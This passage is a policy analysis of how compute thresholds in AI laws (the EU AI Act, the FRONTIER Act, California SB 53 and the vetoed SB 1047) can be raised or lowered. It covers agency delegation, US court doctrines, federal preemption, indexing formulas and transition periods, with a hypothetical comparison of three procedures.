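They would lower a threshold only as a last resort, since a lower one would cover many old models as well as new ones. When an ability spreads to cheaper models, they prefer other tools, such as the Commission's power to designate a single model.

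### What American officials could change

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision, with reasons, on whether an increase is warranted. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation was published and would apply only to later obligations.

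The official can only raise the threshold, which conflicts with the bill's own criteria. These require the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. If better algorithms make a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the official would have to lower the threshold to meet the criteria, but can't. Nor does the official have to consider in the two-year review whether the number is too high. By contrast, the same official would review the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks every year and could tighten or relax them.

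It is also unclear whether an official who raised the threshold too far could lower it again. Agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, and repeal would restore the number in the statute. But a company exempted by the increase could argue that the bill authorises only increases. A careful official might therefore hesitate to use the power at all.

California leaves the decision to its legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the law's coverage by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. A recommendation has no effect until the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it, but legislators can change any part of the law, including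 its use of compute as the measure.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have given an agency more power. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models from 1 January 2027. If the agency had missed that date, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

The agency could have raised or lowered the compute threshold, but lowering it would have achieved almost nothing, because the bill also required a training cost above $100 million and only the legislature could change that figure. At the 2024 price used earlier, a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations cost about $35 million, so the model would have stayed exempt even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. Legislators who want a threshold to move in both directions have to check that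 no other condition prevents it.

| Law or bill | Who decides | Direction | Timing | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either | When necessary | Compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years; 180 days' notice | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds |
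| California SB 53 | Legislature, advised by a state department | Either | Annual advice from 2027 | Anything |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency | Either, but lowering would have had little effect | From 2027 | Compute thresholds only |

### Statute or agency rule

The usual argument for letting an agency set the number is speed. A legislature has many other subjects to deal with, and a bill can fail at several stages. If AB 1 passes in 2027 on the normal schedule, it will take effect on 1 January 2028, more than a year after its introduction.

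But American agencies can be slow too. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the usual federal process, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and issues a final rule. That takes several months to several years. A White House office reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several more months. The agency must then usually wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect, and the FRONTIER Act would extend that wait to 180 days.

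Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause. The Commerce Department waived the normal 30-day wait in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress could also set deadlines or shorten the comment period in the statute.

Recent experience doesn't clearly show that agencies change thresholds faster than legislatures. The European Commission has had the power to change its threshold since 2024 and hasn't used it, while New York amended its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it. The New York case was unusually easy, because legislators were adopting definitions that California had already negotiated. Still, a legal power to act quickly is of little use if officials can't agree whether to raise or lower the threshold.

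Expertise is a stronger reason to delegate. Erben, Negele and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body because its staff would learn how developers count compute and would notice trends that an occasional committee might miss. Such a body needs data as well as skilled staff. California's Department of Technology will have to advise on a compute threshold, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their compute totals.

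Defenders of statutory thresholds reply that elected representatives should decide which companies a law covers. Cutting a threshold tenfold could impose audits or testing on companies that had no part in the original debate. This objection applies more to letting an agency choose the law's aim than to letting it calculate the threshold. A legislature could decide that the law should keep covering models able to give novices serious help with biological weapons, then have an agency estimate how much training compute such models require. The legislature could also limit how far the agency may move the threshold, for example to a factor of three a year.

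Under the raise-only rule, an official may release companies from the law by raising the threshold, but only Congress may add new ones. This protects small developers from an overzealous regulator, a worry close to the one Sacks raised about Anthropic's proposal, but it doesn't guard against a regulator who is too lenient. It also makes the official a target for lobbying, since companies just above the threshold have a strong reason to ask for an increase and the official has no power to grant anyone a decrease.

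Industry influence affects legislatures too, as the changes to SB 53 and SB 1047 show. Agencies are at risk because they depend on the companies they regulate for evidence. Erben, Negele and colleagues warn that developers could reveal or withhold information to influence a threshold, or time their training runs around a scheduled review. Publishing the reasons for each decision, as the FRONTIER Act would require, makes such tactics easier to detect. Also letting independent researchers examine the underlying compute totals and test results, under confidentiality rules where necessary, would help more.

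Frequent changes also make it harder for developers to plan. The researchers estimate that a large training run takes two to six months. Companies order the chips before it starts. A developer could plan a run of 8 × 10^25 operations under one threshold and be covered by another before the run finishes. The researchers suggest that regulators publish a non-binding forecast of future thresholds. Regulators could also promise a minimum interval between changes, with an exception for emergencies.

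### Limits on delegation in US law

A federal agency can set a threshold only if Congress has given it the power. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and they follow an agency's view only as far as they find it persuasive.

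*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy law regulates "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as motors with up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. Today, the court would decide for itself which definition was the better reading of the statute, unless it found that Congress had delegated that choice to the department.

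The same dispute could arise over AI. Suppose Congress covered any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, but didn't authorise an agency to convert that standard into a number for each later year. If an agency announced that 2 × 10^25 operations was the equivalent for 2027, a developer could ask a court to reject the figure. Congress can mostly avoid this by giving an agency explicit power to set and update the threshold. The FRONTIER Act explicitly allows increases, which leaves little room to argue that the official has an implied power to order decreases.

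Even an explicit power has constitutional limits. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing this test only twice, both in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in 2019 for a stricter rule, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in details. The Court kept the existing test in June 2025, when it upheld a federal telephone subsidy. A power to adjust a numerical threshold according to stated criteria should pass the existing test easily, and would have a good chance even under Gorsuch's.

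The major questions doctrine is a greater danger to a broad delegation. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has used it by name to require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political significance. An agency that used a vague safety law to regulate the whole AI industry would be vulnerable, much more so than one that used an express power to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25.

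Narrow powers are easier to defend in court but may not be enough if the measure itself stops working. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. The measure eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An official who may change only a compute threshold could face the same problem if training compute stops being a good indicator of danger. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the agency add a capability test for models below the threshold, within limits stated in the law.

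### Federal preemption of state thresholds

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, as it has in many environmental laws, or it can stop states from adding their own requirements, which is a serious obstacle for a state that wants to lower its threshold.

Together, the raise-only rule and the FRONTIER Act's bar on new state obligations would mean that only Congress could extend transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties to models below 10^26. California couldn't impose these duties through AB 1, and the Under Secretary couldn't impose them by regulation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports and referrals under the bill, but they couldn't extend the duties to more models.

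The earlier draft of the Great American AI Act barred state regulation for three years, which is a long time for a compute threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by 96 percent before the states can act again.

The case for one national threshold is that developers offer the same models everywhere. If California used 10^25, New York 10^26 and Illinois a capability test, a company would have to track several definitions and perhaps write different reports for the same model. This supports a uniform threshold, but not one that can only rise. Congress could keep the threshold uniform while letting the Under Secretary raise or lower it. It could also let states cover smaller models if they used the same forms and duties as the federal law.

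A federal definition could influence California even without preemption. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with federal definitions as far as the law's purposes allow. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^26 but left the states free to differ, the department would still need a reason to recommend 10^25. A good reason would be that the federal threshold missed some of the most capable models in the world.

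### A threshold of 10^26 under three procedures

A hypothetical example shows how much the procedures matter. Suppose three governments each have a threshold of 10^26 operations at the end of 2026, when a certain dangerous ability requires exactly that much training compute. All three want their thresholds to keep covering models with that ability. Training efficiency triples each year, and in December 2027 tests find the ability in a model trained with 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

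One government follows California's procedure. Its experts recommend 10^25 in their report of 1 January 2028, legislators pass a bill that summer, and the new threshold takes effect on 1 January 2029. Another uses a delegated act. Its executive spends five months on consultation and drafting, adopts 10^25 on 1 June 2028 and waits three months for objections. It then repeats the process and has a threshold of 3 × 10^24 in force by 1 June 2029. The last government has a raise-only law like the FRONTIER Act, so its official cannot lower the threshold.

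| Date | Compute the ability requires | Legislature | Delegated act | Raise-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| End of 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 September 2028 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 January 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 June 2029 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| End of 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^26 |

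The legislature's new threshold covers every model with the ability for only about five weeks. By early February 2029, a developer can produce the ability with less than 10^25 operations, and the law does not apply to the resulting model. Over the three years, every model with the ability is covered for about 12 months under the delegated acts, about one month under the legislature's thresholds and not at all under the raise-only rule.

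The legislature could have allowed for its own delay by enacting 3 × 10^24 instead of 10^25. The lower threshold would have covered models with the ability throughout 2029. It would also have covered many more harmless models, so this approach suits light duties better than expensive ones.

The raise-only rule works well if the aim is to cover only the largest models. Suppose the official proposes a threshold of 10^27 in January 2028 and issues the final regulation on 1 October. The new threshold takes effect 180 days later, on 30 March 2029. If the largest run has tripled each year, the ideal threshold by then is about 1.2 × 10^27, close to the official's figure. But the bill's stated criteria concern catastrophic risk, and under those criteria raising the threshold would be a move in the wrong direction.

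### Indexing and expiry dates

A legislature can avoid voting on every change to a threshold by writing a formula into the law. The formula could divide the compute threshold by three every January, or set it each year at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Developers could then plan ahead, at least under the first formula.

A fixed schedule may lower the threshold at the wrong rate. Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations and divides it by three each year because it assumes efficiency triples. After three years the threshold is 3.7 × 10^24. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations now takes 10^23, and the threshold is 37 times too high. If efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold is about a third of what it should be and covers models that lack the ability.

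No government publishes an index of algorithmic efficiency comparable to the consumer price index. Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest that regulators might fund ablation studies, in which researchers train a model with and without an improvement to measure its effect. These experiments are prohibitively expensive for the largest models, and results from small models may not apply to large ones. An index based on the largest training run is easier to calculate, but a leading developer could manipulate it by announcing a huge run that raises the threshold above its own smaller models.

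A law could provide that its threshold lapses after two years unless the legislature renews or replaces it, which would force a decision without dictating the outcome. The effect depends on what follows a lapse. If the duties disappear, opponents of the law can end them by delaying a vote. If the threshold falls automatically to 10^25, companies that want a higher one have a reason to negotiate. SB 1047, by contrast, would have kept the existing threshold if the agency did nothing.

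Individual models can also leave a category as regulators learn more about them. The US Toxic Substances Control Act distinguishes chemicals on a government list from new ones, which need review before manufacture. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* considers a similar distinction between well-understood AI models and those whose abilities are still unknown. This would suit a law meant to discover new dangers, because it could release old models without raising the threshold for new ones. It would work poorly for a law meant to control a known danger, because a well-understood model can still help people make weapons.

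### Incidents, designation and transition periods

Officials should consider some evidence before the next scheduled review. A law could require them to reconsider a threshold within, say, 60 days of a serious incident involving a model below it. The attack on Hugging Face had a similar effect without such a rule, as a California legislator introduced AB 1 within five months of OpenAI's disclosure.

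Letting incidents trigger a threshold review works only if officials hear about incidents involving models below the threshold, and developers usually have no duty to report those. A law could also let a worrying test result trigger a review, so that officials needn't wait for harm.

Case-by-case designation is faster than changing the threshold for everyone. If the European Commission learns that a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations is as capable as the best models, it can designate that model without also designating a hundred weaker ones trained with the same amount of compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues argue that this power makes an imperfect threshold tolerable. But the Commission needs staff to investigate each model.

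The Commission has also "de-prioritized" the rules on criteria for designating models, according to an internal document from February 2026 that Bertuzzi (2026) reported on in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. It can still designate models under the existing criteria in Annex XIII. American legislators could keep a fixed numerical threshold in law and add a similar power to designate models, with written reasons and a right of appeal.

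Lowering a threshold also requires a transition period, because it brings in companies that may have no safety framework, along with models they released years ago. Raising one removes duties, so companies need no time to prepare. The European Commission notes that the AI Act gave providers of general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 two more years to comply. Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold might have to exclude models developed before a certain date.

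Permanently excluding older models would make little sense in a law aimed at a known danger, because a model that can help with a weapon does not become safer with age. The transition period could instead vary by duty. A company could have six months or a year to write a framework and arrange an audit, and could publish its first transparency report with its next release. It could start reporting serious incidents almost immediately, since that duty requires little work until an incident occurs.
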